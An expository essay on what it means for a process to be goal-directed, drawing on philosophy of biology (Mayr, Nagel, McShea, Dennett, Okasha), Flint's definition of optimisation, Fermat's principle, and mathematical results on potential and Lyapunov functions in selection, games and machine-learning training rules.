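In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" for systems that are directed to an end without a creator or any influence from the future. He did not explain what makes a system directed to an end. Ernst Mayr defined a teleonomic process as one that an internal program guides towards an end point. For example, a salmon swims to the stream where it hatched because of a partly genetic, partly learned program that existed before the journey began. Mayr's definition applies to organisms but not to evolution itself, because no program guides evolution.

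Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. Okasha adds that DNA is not much like a program, because gene activity often depends on surrounding conditions. He suggests looking instead for an inner state that represents the goal, which a system could compare with its present state. This suits some animal behaviour, but it is much harder to believe that a tadpole's genome represents a frog. Training code fits the program account, since it is literally a program and leads towards an end point. It does not fit the representation account, because it contains no representation of where the loss is lowest.

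Nagel judged whether a system has a goal by its behaviour. He looked for plasticity, meaning that the system can reach its goal from many starting points and by different routes, and persistence, meaning that it gets back on course after a disturbance. The human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent in this way. But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Nagel thought it absurd to say that the marble has a goal, so he added a requirement to exclude simple effects of physical law. Okasha finds this requirement obscure. He also doubts that behaviour can settle what a system's goal is. A salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up, in which case the stream explains its journey even though the salmon will never reach it.

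McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, accepts that the marble is slightly goal-directed and builds on that idea. On this view, called field theory, persistence and plasticity nearly always come from a larger structure that surrounds the moving thing and guides it wherever it is. For a homing torpedo, the structure is the sound spreading from the target ship, and for a sea turtle returning to its home beach, it is the Earth's magnetic field.

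In McShea's account, the local ecology directs an evolving population towards a goal. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island, and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonised it again, and flightlessness evolved again. McShea counts this repetition as plasticity. He argues that most large-scale evolutionary trends are goal-directed in this sense, but denies that any intention guides them or that any outcome was inevitable.

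The rails are better evidence of plasticity than of persistence. Two colonisations ended in the same way, but McShea only infers that chance variation pushed the population off course and that it recovered. The theory is also extremely permissive. In one of McShea's illustrations, someone moves a helium balloon ten feet north. Each atom inside bounces about at random but ends up, on average, ten feet further north. McShea describes the atom's path as persistent and plastic, though few people would say that the atom had a goal.

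McShea answers that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that low degrees of it are unremarkable. He also admits that describing an ecological field restates natural selection, and he uses the description to show what selection shares with other goal-directed systems. His position is coherent, but it makes "evolution is goal-directed" a much weaker claim than it sounds. It means that populations in similar conditions tend to change in similar ways and to resist being diverted.

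### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that something has goals if treating it as having them successfully predicts its behaviour. To take what he called the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. A thermostat ought to believe that the room is at 17 degrees, because its sensor reads 17. It ought to want 20, because the owner has set the dial there, so we can predict that it will turn on the heating. According to *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021), Dennett thinks a thermostat's preferences differ from an adult's only in complexity. As-if goals are also tested by prediction, but a person can use them without accepting that passing this test is all there is to having a goal.

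A bad explanation can still give good predictions. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. They seem to scan the ground first and plan a route, and someone who assumed this would often predict their path correctly. But Okasha, drawing on work by Louise Barrett, reports that experiments found no planning. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its view. Someone satisfied with the planning explanation would have had no reason to look for this rule, and would mispredict the spider's path wherever the lines led it astray.

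Natural selection raises a different difficulty, because only half of the stance, the attribution of desires, helps to explain it. Dennett often wrote of selection as "Mother Nature". von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, objects that Mother Nature's beliefs add nothing to the explanation, since she simply does what she "desires". By contrast, if someone puts a candle under the thermostat's sensor and it turns the heating off in a cold room, a false belief is a useful way to describe what went wrong. Selection has nothing that corresponds to the sensor. Gradient descent lies somewhere in between, because its estimate of the slope can be wrong.

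### Organisms as agents, and selection as an agent

Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as choosing in order to achieve a goal. In the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha distinguishes two kinds. The first treats the products of evolution as agents, usually organisms but sometimes genes or groups. A cactus, for example, "wants" to survive and grows spines to keep animals from eating it. The second treats natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants.

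Okasha defends attributing goals to organisms because the practice depends on a fact that biologists can check, which he calls unity of purpose. For an organism to have it, its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its reproductive success. This is usually the case, since organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their own genes. Saying what a meerkat is trying to do therefore conveys something that a list of its traits' separate functions would leave out.

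The condition also shows where such talk breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome that destroys all sperm bearing a Y. This leaves the fly with far fewer sperm, but all the surviving ones carry the variant X. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This does not help the ant, but the fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. As Okasha says, a biologist who treats the fly or the ant as a fully unified agent will not understand what is happening.

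Okasha would drop the kind of agential thinking that treats selection itself as an agent. According to Veit, Okasha objects that it reinforces the mistaken idea of selection as a directed process that leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. Theorems on fitness maximisation hold only under particular assumptions. Unlike an organism, whose traits can all serve one end, a population undergoing selection has no comparable set of parts working together, only individuals that leave different numbers of offspring.

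Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, thinks that Okasha relies too heavily on unity of purpose. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile, which helps those genes because mitochondria pass down the female line. Okasha says that male sterility can't be the plant's goal. Wilson asks why one shouldn't say that the plant "tolerates" it, as people tolerate plenty of conflict within themselves. Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, in plants as in people. But a biologist could say that the plant "tolerates" anything its mitochondria did, so the description predicts nothing.

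### Does talk of agents mislead biologists?

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that agential thinking is risky even about genes and organisms. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he called it "something of a trap". He wrote that it can help with particular problems, but that people find it hard to stop once they start, and that it misleads them when they think about the foundations of evolution. They come to expect a plot behind every outcome, a habit he called "Darwinian paranoia", borrowing the term.

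His main example is Richard Dawkins's picture of the selfish gene. Evolution by natural selection requires only inherited differences in breeding success, and nothing has to last for thousands of generations. The idea that something must last that long comes from the metaphor of evolution as a contest between agents, since anything that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to survive throughout, at least in the form of copies. Genes then look like the obvious candidates for the agents.

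Dennett was not persuaded. He replied in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews with the same title as the book. He praised the book highly, but complained that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists led astray and had found none. Dennett considered the mixture of literal and metaphorical talk that worried Godfrey-Smith "a feature, not a bug", because he saw no sharp line in nature between real agents and as-if ones.

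Veit set out to supply the missing examples. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in a beaker of broth, mutants appear that produce glue and stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise that live in the mat without making glue, and as they multiply the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants cheats. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that cheats could save the group, because they can swim off and found new mats, like seeds. In a later experiment by Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014), groups whose life cycle made use of cheats became fitter than groups from which the researchers purged them. Veit argues that the idea looks almost obvious in hindsight, and that the word "cheat", which suggests a problem to be solved, helped to hide it. He cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who prefers the terms "producers" and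 "non-producers".

This is a real example but not a strong one, because nobody knows how soon biologists would have had the idea with a more neutral vocabulary. Rainey and Kerr had it while calling the cells "cheats", and went on to describe the same cells as possible saviours. Veit acknowledges that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking in terms of agents at all.

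The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner gives the most practical defence. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that the concept is justified by the testable predictions it helps biologists make. Scientists often attribute false properties to things. Biologists who study rabbit numbers, for example, sometimes treat the population size as a complex number. To predict a trait, biologists often work out its best value, and "best" only makes sense relative to some agent's goal. They don't have to believe that the real trait has reached that value. People are also much better at solving problems about agents than problems about gene frequencies.

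Okasha replied in *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin* (2019) that frequent use doesn't prove usefulness if the habit is close to addictive, as Veit reports. Gardner still seems right about cases where someone tests the prediction, because the data can then correct a misleading picture. But Godfrey-Smith's argument about long-lasting genes concerned the general description of what evolution is, which no experiment was likely to correct.

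### Claims that rule nothing out

Predictions matter for a more basic reason, which is that everything maximises something. Take gradient descent on w² with a step size of exactly 1, where w alternates between 3 and −3 indefinitely. Define a function U that equals 1 for exactly that sequence and 0 for every other:

U(3, −3, 3, −3, …) = 1, and U(anything else) = 0

The program maximises U perfectly, but any system perfectly maximises some function if one writes down its behaviour first and then builds the function to match. Saying that a system maximises some function therefore gives no information about it. This is the triviality problem. A goal claim has content only if someone can state the goal without first looking up the behaviour, and if some possible behaviour would show the claim to be false. "The rule looks for the minimum" has content, because it is false at this step size. Numerical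 measures of goal-directedness in AI systems must meet the same conditions.

However, a claim that a system optimises something needs to do more than rule something out. The AI researcher Daniel Filan considered the proposal that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. This makes a bottle cap an optimiser of the water in the bottle, since without the cap much of the water would spill or evaporate. The claim does rule something out, because it would be false of a cap with a hole in it. Yet the cap, which Hubinger and colleagues also use as an example, does no searching. Filan's other example is a liver, which would count as optimising its owner's bank balance because a person without a liver would earn far less money, and this seems wrong.

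### A wide basin and a small target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* excludes the cap by defining an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The cap fails this definition because its basin and its target are the same set, all the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle. If a drop gets out, the cap does not bring it back.

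A ball in a bowl passes the basin test, so Flint sides with McShea against Nagel. The ball ends at the bottom wherever it starts inside the rim, even if it is nudged on the way. Flint regards it as a weak case because few kinds of disturbance leave the outcome unchanged. A barrier halfway down would stop the ball, whereas a robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. But a tiny change to the robot's memory might make it carry the ball to the top instead, and no comparably small change would make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint calls the robot's capacity to be redirected in this way retargetability. This property is closer than the basin test to what people usually mean by having a goal.

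A thermostat also passes, but so does a heater without one. Suppose a heater that is always on keeps a room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 20, and it returns to 20 after someone opens a window and shuts it again. But when it is −5 outside, the room settles at 15. With a thermostat set to 20, and a heater strong enough to keep the room up to 30 degrees warmer than outside, the room stays near 20 for any outside temperature from −10 to 20. The thermostat makes the system robust to changes in the weather, and turning its dial changes the target temperature.

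Flint's example of gradient descent is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.001. It starts at x = 1, moves to 1.004 on the first step, and eventually reaches about 1.41421. Flint points out that the program still reaches the same answer if someone overwrites x while it is running, which is very unusual for computer code.

This is true only for some replacement values. The update is

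new x = x − 0.004 × x × (x² − 2)

If someone changes x to −1, the program goes to −1.41421, which is an equally good minimum but not the square root of 2. If they change it to 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops immediately and returns 0. If they change it to 30, the next two values are about −78 and 1,802, and the numbers keep growing. The program therefore has a basin with edges, like the bowl. Flint says that all basins have edges, but the essay's description of this example leaves them out, since it says the starting guess can be "any number whatsoever".

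To apply the test to a neural network, one can define the target as all parameter settings with low loss. The basin is then the range of starting settings from which training reaches the target. The basin's width and a run's ability to recover from disturbance have to be measured. Even a clear pass would show only where the training process tends to go, not what goals the finished model has. Flint applies the test to whole systems and declines to say whether a liver is an optimiser, comparing the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

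One problem with the definition is that the observer chooses the target. Flint says that billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. But suppose the target is every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest. The balls reach that target from any starting motion, even if one of them is moved along the way, and the resting states are a tiny fraction of all the possible states of motion. The table therefore meets the definition of an optimising system. This claim isn't trivial in the way that U was, since it would be false of balls that never stopped, but it only describes friction. Flint's test is a good way to find processes whose outcomes one can predict without knowing the details, but some of those processes will be uninteresting.

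### The path of least time

Some laws of physics mention an end point even though nothing in the process aims at it. In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light at a water surface from the principle that light takes the path of least time between two points. Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above the surface of a pool, and a coin lies 4 metres below the surface and 7 metres away horizontally. Light travels through water at about three-quarters of its speed in air. Let one unit of time be the time light takes to travel one metre in air.

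If the light enters the water 4 metres along, it covers 5 metres in air and 5 metres in water, which takes

5 + 5 ÷ 0.75 = 11.67 units

The straight path from the lamp to the coin enters the water 3 metres along and takes light 11.79 units of time. A path that enters at 5 metres also takes 11.79 units. The quickest path enters at 4 metres, and light from the lamp to the coin follows it.

The local law of refraction gives the same path without using the coin's position. Light slows down as it enters the water, so the side of a slanting wave that enters first falls behind the other, and the wave turns. The sideways distance that the light covers per metre of travel therefore changes in proportion to its speed. This distance was 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 metres in the air, so it is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 metres in the water. The light now moves 3 metres sideways and 4 metres down for every 5 metres of travel, which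 brings it exactly to the coin.

Fermat's calculation starts from the coin's position and gives the light's route, whereas the local calculation starts from the direction in which the light left the lamp and gives the place where it arrives. Light that leaves in another direction misses the coin, and light knocked off course doesn't correct itself, so the path fails Flint's test even though a law about minimising predicts it. Fermat's contemporary Claude Clerselier rightly objected that the principle couldn't be the cause of anything, because nature acts without foreknowledge or choice, but this doesn't make the principle's predictions wrong.

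Explaining light's path by a goal of taking the shortest route works only within limits. Imagine a circular mirror with a radius of 4 metres that reflects inwards, and two points A and B, 3 metres to the left and right of its centre. Light from A that strikes the top of the mirror reflects to B, travelling 5 + 5 = 10 metres. If it struck the mirror ten degrees to either side of the top, the journey would be only 9.96 metres, so the light takes a longer route than the ones beside it. The local law, that light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrived, still gives the correct path.

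Fermat's principle, as physicists now state it, requires that the travel time along the real path hardly change when one shifts the path slightly, not that it be the least. Light waves on neighbouring paths then arrive in step and reinforce one another. Someone who believed that light wants to save time would not have expected the reflection from the top of the mirror.

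## Mathematical results on which processes always improve something

Mathematicians use two kinds of function to study whether a step-by-step process always improves some quantity. A potential function is one whose slope gives the direction of movement at every point. The loss is a potential function for gradient descent, because each update is the slope of the loss times a negative number. A Lyapunov function meets a weaker condition, that it never rises as the process runs. Height is a Lyapunov function for a hiker who zigzags down a hill without ever climbing. It is also a potential function only if the hiker always takes the steepest way down.

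If a process has a potential function and its steps are small enough, the potential is also a Lyapunov function. With large steps the loss can rise, as it did for w at a step size of 1.1. A process can have a Lyapunov function without having a potential function, and many processes that seem to be moving toward some outcome have no potential function.

### A test for a potential function

If a process has only one parameter, every continuous update rule has a potential function, which one can find by adding up the updates along the line. With two parameters, the updates also have to fit together. Suppose that a height function exists, and consider the four corners of a small square on the map. The eastward climb along the northern edge exceeds the one along the southern edge by

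(NE − NW) − (SE − SW)

and the northward climb along the eastern edge exceeds the one along the western edge by

(NE − SE) − (NW − SW)

The two mixed second derivatives of a smooth potential function are equal, so if a rule moves x at rate F and y at rate G, a potential function can exist only if F changes with y at the same rate as G changes with x. With more parameters, the same must hold for every pair, so the matrix of partial derivatives, which lists how each parameter's update changes with each parameter, must be symmetric.

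For smooth updates, symmetry is also enough to guarantee a potential function. Charles and Rush (2021), in *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning*, use this result, known as the Poincaré lemma, for updates defined at every point in space. It also holds on any simple region without holes. If the region has a hole, an update can pass the symmetry test everywhere and still have no potential function. For example, an update that circles a missing point at a suitable speed passes the test, but its potential function would have to fall all the way round each lap and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

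A two-player game shows how a process can fail the test. Let f = xy, and suppose that one player changes x to lower f while the other changes y to raise it, each following the slope of f. Then x moves at rate −y and y moves at rate x. The first rate changes with y at −1 and the second changes with x at +1, so no potential function exists. From x = 1, y = 0, the players go to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), and back to (1, 0). Meanwhile f swings between 0.5 and −0.5. Both players move in the right direction at every moment, but together they go round in a circle. (This is for continuous movement. A program that takes steps of 0.1 goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further out, and so it spirals outwards.)

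If each player also faces a penalty for moving away from zero, the first player lowers xy + x²/2 and the second raises xy − y²/2. The rates become −y − x and x − y. The test still fails, with the same −1 and +1, so the game has no potential function. But x² + y² now falls at a rate of twice its own value, which makes it a Lyapunov function, and the players spiral in to (0, 0). Saying that the players are "heading for" the centre correctly describes where they end up, though they never move straight towards it.

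### Selection with fixed fitnesses

Natural selection can also have a quantity that it always improves. Suppose that half of a population has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2, and that these values don't depend on how common each type is. Mean fitness starts at 1.1. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, of the population, and mean fitness rises to about 1.109.

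The size of this rise follows from a general formula. Each type's new share is its old share times its fitness divided by the mean. The new mean is therefore the average squared fitness divided by the old mean, and subtracting the old mean gives

rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

In the example, each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, and 0.01 ÷ 1.1 is about 0.009. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

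This is the simplest case of what the geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. In sexual species, parents pass on genes but not whole combinations of genes. Fisher therefore used the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness predicted by adding up the average effects of individual genes. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he showed that the change in mean fitness due to natural selection equals this variance divided by mean fitness.

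People often interpret the theorem as a claim that mean fitness as a whole rises at this rate. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* derives that result for a model in which the environment is the same before and after selection. As *Causal attribution by the chain rule* explains, Fisher's own claim covered only the change in mean fitness caused by changing gene frequencies, with the average effects of the genes held constant. Those effects may change too, because a gene's value can depend on the weather, on other species, or on which genes are common in the population. Fisher grouped such changes under "deterioration of the environment" and expected them to cancel most of the gain from selection in the long run.

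George Price showed that Fisher's theorem is correct when read this way. According to *The purpose of adaptation*, he was disappointed that it did not prove more. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) derives a formula for the total change, which adds terms for new mutations and for selection that favours intermediate traits. Fisher's theorem shows that selection's own contribution to mean fitness is never negative, but it does not show that a population becomes fitter.

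### Selection that lowers mean fitness

Selection can even make a population less fit in every generation. Suppose animals meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an animal has more offspring by defecting whatever the other does, but both have more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

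If 90 per cent of the animals cooperate, a cooperator averages 2.7 offspring and a defector 4.6, and the mean is 2.89. One generation later, cooperators are down to 84 per cent and the mean is 2.82. The change has two parts:

- If the two types had kept their fitnesses of 2.7 and 4.6, the larger share of defectors would have raised the mean by 0.11. This is the variance, 0.325, divided by the mean, as Fisher's theorem says.
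- But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so a cooperator's fitness drops to 2.52 and a defector's to 4.36. This lowers the mean by 0.19.

*The purpose of adaptation* divides up the effects of selection for selfishness in the same way. In this game, mean fitness is 1 + 3c − c², where c is the share of cooperators, so it falls as c falls. A defector always has 1 + c more offspring than a cooperator, so selection keeps lowering mean fitness until no cooperators are left and mean fitness is 1.

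Selection still has a direction here, because the share of defectors never falls. Saying that selection "favours defectors" gives correct predictions, while saying that it "improves the population" gives a wrong one in every generation. Each animal ends up doing what is best for itself given what the others do, so an as-if goal of having more offspring works for the individual but not for the population. The hens that pecked their neighbours were a similar case.

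Whether mean fitness can fall depends on how payoffs vary with the mix of types, which biologists call frequency dependence. If the two animals in every encounter received equal payoffs, mean fitness could not fall, because whatever helped one would help the other equally.

In rock-paper-scissors, mean fitness stays constant. Suppose each animal has some baseline fitness, gains 1 by winning an encounter and loses 1 by losing it. One animal's gain is always another's loss, so the average payoff is always zero. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2026) studies games like this using the replicator equation, a standard model in which each type's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average.

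In a population that is 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, rock's payoff is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper's payoff is 0.3 and scissors' is −0.2. Paper therefore spreads, which raises the payoff for scissors. Scissors then spread, which raises the payoff for rock. Selection on its own raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the variance in payoffs, initially 0.04, but the change in opponents lowers it at the same rate. The product of the three shares, here 0.03, also stays constant, which keeps the population on a closed loop around the even mix, which it never reaches. Yin and colleagues prove a similar result for zero-sum games with four types, where, if no type dies out, every mixture of all four is either an equilibrium or part of a loop.

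### Learning rules that follow no function's slope

Some machine learning methods also fail the potential test, even when they consist of gradient steps. Federated averaging trains a single model on data that stays on many devices, such as phones. A server sends out the current parameters, each device takes several gradient steps on its own loss, and the server averages the results. If each device takes only one step, the method is gradient descent on the average loss.

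With more steps per round, the process can settle at a different point. Suppose one device has the loss w²/2, which is lowest at 0, and another has 4.5(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0.9. With ten steps of size 0.1 per round, the second device gets almost all the way to 1 each round, while the first gets only about two-thirds of the way to 0, so the server settles at about 0.61 instead of 0.9. For quadratic losses like these, and for some others, Charles and Rush show that federated averaging is exactly gradient descent on a surrogate loss that nobody wrote down. The process can still be described by a goal in such cases, but the goal is to minimise this surrogate loss, not the average loss that the engineers meant to minimise.

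In other cases no surrogate loss exists, because applying a slope rule repeatedly can destroy the symmetry that the test requires. For instance, the slopes of x²y are 2xy and x². Charles and Rush feed these slopes back into the same two formulas and get 4x³y and 4x²y². The first changes with y at a rate of 4x³ and the second changes with x at a rate of 8xy². These rates differ, so the test fails. They also construct a pair of devices, each with two dips in its loss, for which the server's model circles indefinitely from some starting points. They designed these losses to produce circling, so the example doesn't show how often it happens with real phones.

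Temporal-difference learning, a basic method in reinforcement learning, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Suppose a robot always walks from room A to room B, then to room C, then back to A. When the robot leaves A, the program moves its estimate for A towards the reward just received plus a slightly reduced version of its estimate for B. The update for A therefore depends on the estimate for B, but the update for B depends on the estimate for C and not on the one for A. This makes the matrix of these dependences asymmetric, so the updates do not follow the slope of any function.

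Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, prove that the method still makes progress when its estimates are weighted sums of features of each situation. The average update makes the same progress towards its resting point as a suitably scaled gradient step on a certain bowl-shaped function. The game with costs works in the same way, with x² + y² as the bowl. The rest of the players' movement is sideways, which brings them neither nearer to the centre nor further away. With small enough steps, the distance to the resting point therefore shrinks on average. That guarantee does not extend to estimates made by neural networks, for which the method can diverge.

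If the robot walked between each pair of rooms equally often in both directions, the updates would depend on one another equally. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) proves that the method is then exactly gradient descent. So whether the same program has a potential function depends on how the robot moves.

A learning rule can also reach zero error after first increasing the loss. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, consider networks in which some connections change in the opposite direction to gradient descent, as might happen in a brain whose connections follow different rules. Their smallest example has two weights whose product should equal a target, such as 1. The first weight follows gradient descent and the second moves in the opposite direction. If the weights start at 2 and 1, their product rises from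 2 to 2.5 before falling to 1, where the error is zero. But if both start at 0.5, they circle forever and their product never exceeds 0.25. In large networks, Ninou and colleagues find that solutions can remain stable with a moderate share of reversed connections, depending on the network's shape. In some simulations, the reversed connections speed up learning.

### Policy gradients and discounting

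Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions, as the rule for θ did in the example with answers A and B. For longer tasks, they often use a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. To follow the slope of the discounted total exactly, a program must also give less weight to updates for later decisions, but many programs don't. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the update these programs use need not be the slope of any function.

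Their example has two decisions. Choosing "right" at the first leads to the second, where "right" earns a reward of 1. Any other choice ends the task with no reward. Each decision has its own parameter. With a discount factor of 0.9 and even odds at both decisions, the derivative of the first parameter's update with respect to the second parameter is 0.056, while the derivative of the second's update with respect to the first is 0.063. These derivatives differ, so there is no potential function. However, both updates always make "right" more likely, which raises the chance of a reward throughout.

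In another of their examples, a single parameter sets the probability of choosing action 1 at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 at the first step and −2 at the second, and choosing it at the second step also gives 100 later. Action 2 gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. With a discount factor of 0, the update ignores the delayed reward. The second step then pushes towards action 2 twice as hard as the first pushes towards action 1, so the agent ends up always choosing action 2. This gives it the lowest possible total reward, −99, and the lowest possible first reward, −1, which is the only reward the discounted objective counts.

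The update fails because it climbs the function −2p, where p is the probability of action 1, and nobody wanted to maximise that function. The lack of a potential function can't be the reason, because a potential must exist when there is only one parameter. A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for ordinary values such as 0.99 when tasks are long.

Nota and Thomas also examined eight popular algorithms. All eight left out the explicit weighting of later decisions, and only one of the eight papers pointed this out. Nota and Thomas's proof does not fully cover all eight algorithms, because some use old data or add other terms, and some, such as PPO, improve a temporary objective computed from a fixed batch. They leave open why these methods often work well in practice.

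The goal description is much more accurate for one important use of reinforcement learning, training language models to answer questions that are marked right or wrong. Each whole answer can count as a single action, so there are no later decisions to discount. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms climb an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. If that probability is t, the basic method, REINFORCE, climbs t. A method that trains only on the correct answers climbs something close to log t, and an idealised version of GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning, climbs the arcsine of √t.

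These functions all favour correct answers, but they give different weights to hard questions. REINFORCE gives a question that the model gets right 1 per cent of the time the same weight as one it gets right half the time. GRPO gives the harder question about 5 times as much weight as the easier one, and the logarithm gives it 50 times as much. If the model could get everything right, all three would have the same best result. So "training pushes the model towards answers marked correct" accurately describes all three, but it leaves out which questions get the most weight.

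### Conley's theorem

In a sense, almost every process of this kind improves something. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every flow on a compact space has a complete Lyapunov function. A flow is a continuous rule that gives the state of a system after any length of time from any starting point. A compact space is, roughly, one that is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity. In the version of the theorem given in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), the function falls strictly along every path, except among "chain recurrent" states, where it stays constant on each connected piece.

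A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it by following the flow and making occasional jumps, however small the jumps are required to be. Resting points and loops are chain recurrent, and so are some states that the flow alone would never revisit. Conley's function therefore separates the states where the system makes irreversible progress from those where it may cycle.

The chain recurrent part can be the whole system. In the game f = xy, restricted to a disc around the centre, every state lies on a circle or at the centre, and small jumps connect each circle to its neighbours. The entire disc is therefore one chain recurrent piece, and Conley's function must be constant on it. Such a function never rises, but it can't be used to predict how the state will move. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, prove that the same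 is true of rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation.

By contrast, the function is informative for a coordination game, where two players do better by making the same choice. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, note that under the replicator equation this game has only five chain recurrent pieces, each a single resting point. From anywhere else, the players make progress they can't undo. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the whole space is again a single chain recurrent piece.

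Conley's theorem comes close to having the triviality problem, because constructing a complete Lyapunov function also requires knowing the flow first. This function is more useful than the earlier function U, because it must be continuous and shows which changes are irreversible. But the theorem alone doesn't determine what the function measures, so it can't justify calling that quantity fitness, accuracy or reward. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to training with random batches, because a flow always follows the same path from a given state.

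### Games in which no rule always reaches equilibrium

Economists often describe players as heading for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Strategies may be random, such as choosing rock a third of the time. Milionis and colleagues prove that in some games this description cannot be fully true, because no flow has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent states. Under any flow in such a game, either some starting points lead to a loop or to a resting point that is not an equilibrium, or players starting at some equilibria move away from them.

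The game has two players with three strategies each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional space of strategies. That space has no hole, so if every starting point led to the loop in the way the theorem requires, the flow would continuously shrink a solid region onto a ring, which is impossible without tearing the region. The proof doesn't depend on how the players learn, or on whether they try to increase their payoffs.

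Milionis and colleagues show that a range of similar games still has no suitable flow even if players only have to come close to equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Their method works for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

However, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the exact version of the result needs both a degenerate game, in which payoffs coincide in a way that almost never happens by chance, and a strong definition of convergence. In non-degenerate games, the very simple rule of choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it always works, and the remaining distance is a Lyapunov function.

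Unlike gradient descent on w², this rule uses its destination to decide where to move. This is also its weakness, because someone has to find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game must have steps that are similarly hard to compute. They have proved a related result about any rule that reaches equilibrium in every game while steadily lowering a Lyapunov function. If the rule's steps are quick to compute, the Lyapunov function cannot also be quick to compute, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same. Players following such a rule would improve something at every step, but nobody could efficiently check their progress in every game.

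## Observations of living things predicted as if selection had a goal

In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, argued for divine providence from 82 years of London christening records, which listed more boys than girls every year. If boys and girls were equally likely, Arbuthnot reasoned, the probability of this was less than ½ multiplied by itself 82 times, so it could not be due to chance. Boys were more likely than girls to die before marriage, and a benevolent designer who wanted equal numbers of husbands and wives would supply extra boys to offset this. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* recounts that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli replied that chance would explain the records well if the probability of a boy were 18/35. This answers Arbuthnot's calculation but doesn't explain why the probability should be so close to a half.

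### Why sons and daughters are about equally common

Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation of equal sex ratios in 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. Suppose 100 males and 300 females have 1,200 offspring between them. The average female then has 4 and the average male has 12, so a son brings his parents three times as many grandchildren as a daughter does. Any inherited tendency to have sons will spread. As it spreads, males become more common and the advantage shrinks, disappearing when the sexes are equal in number. If males start out more common, daughters have the advantage for the same reason.

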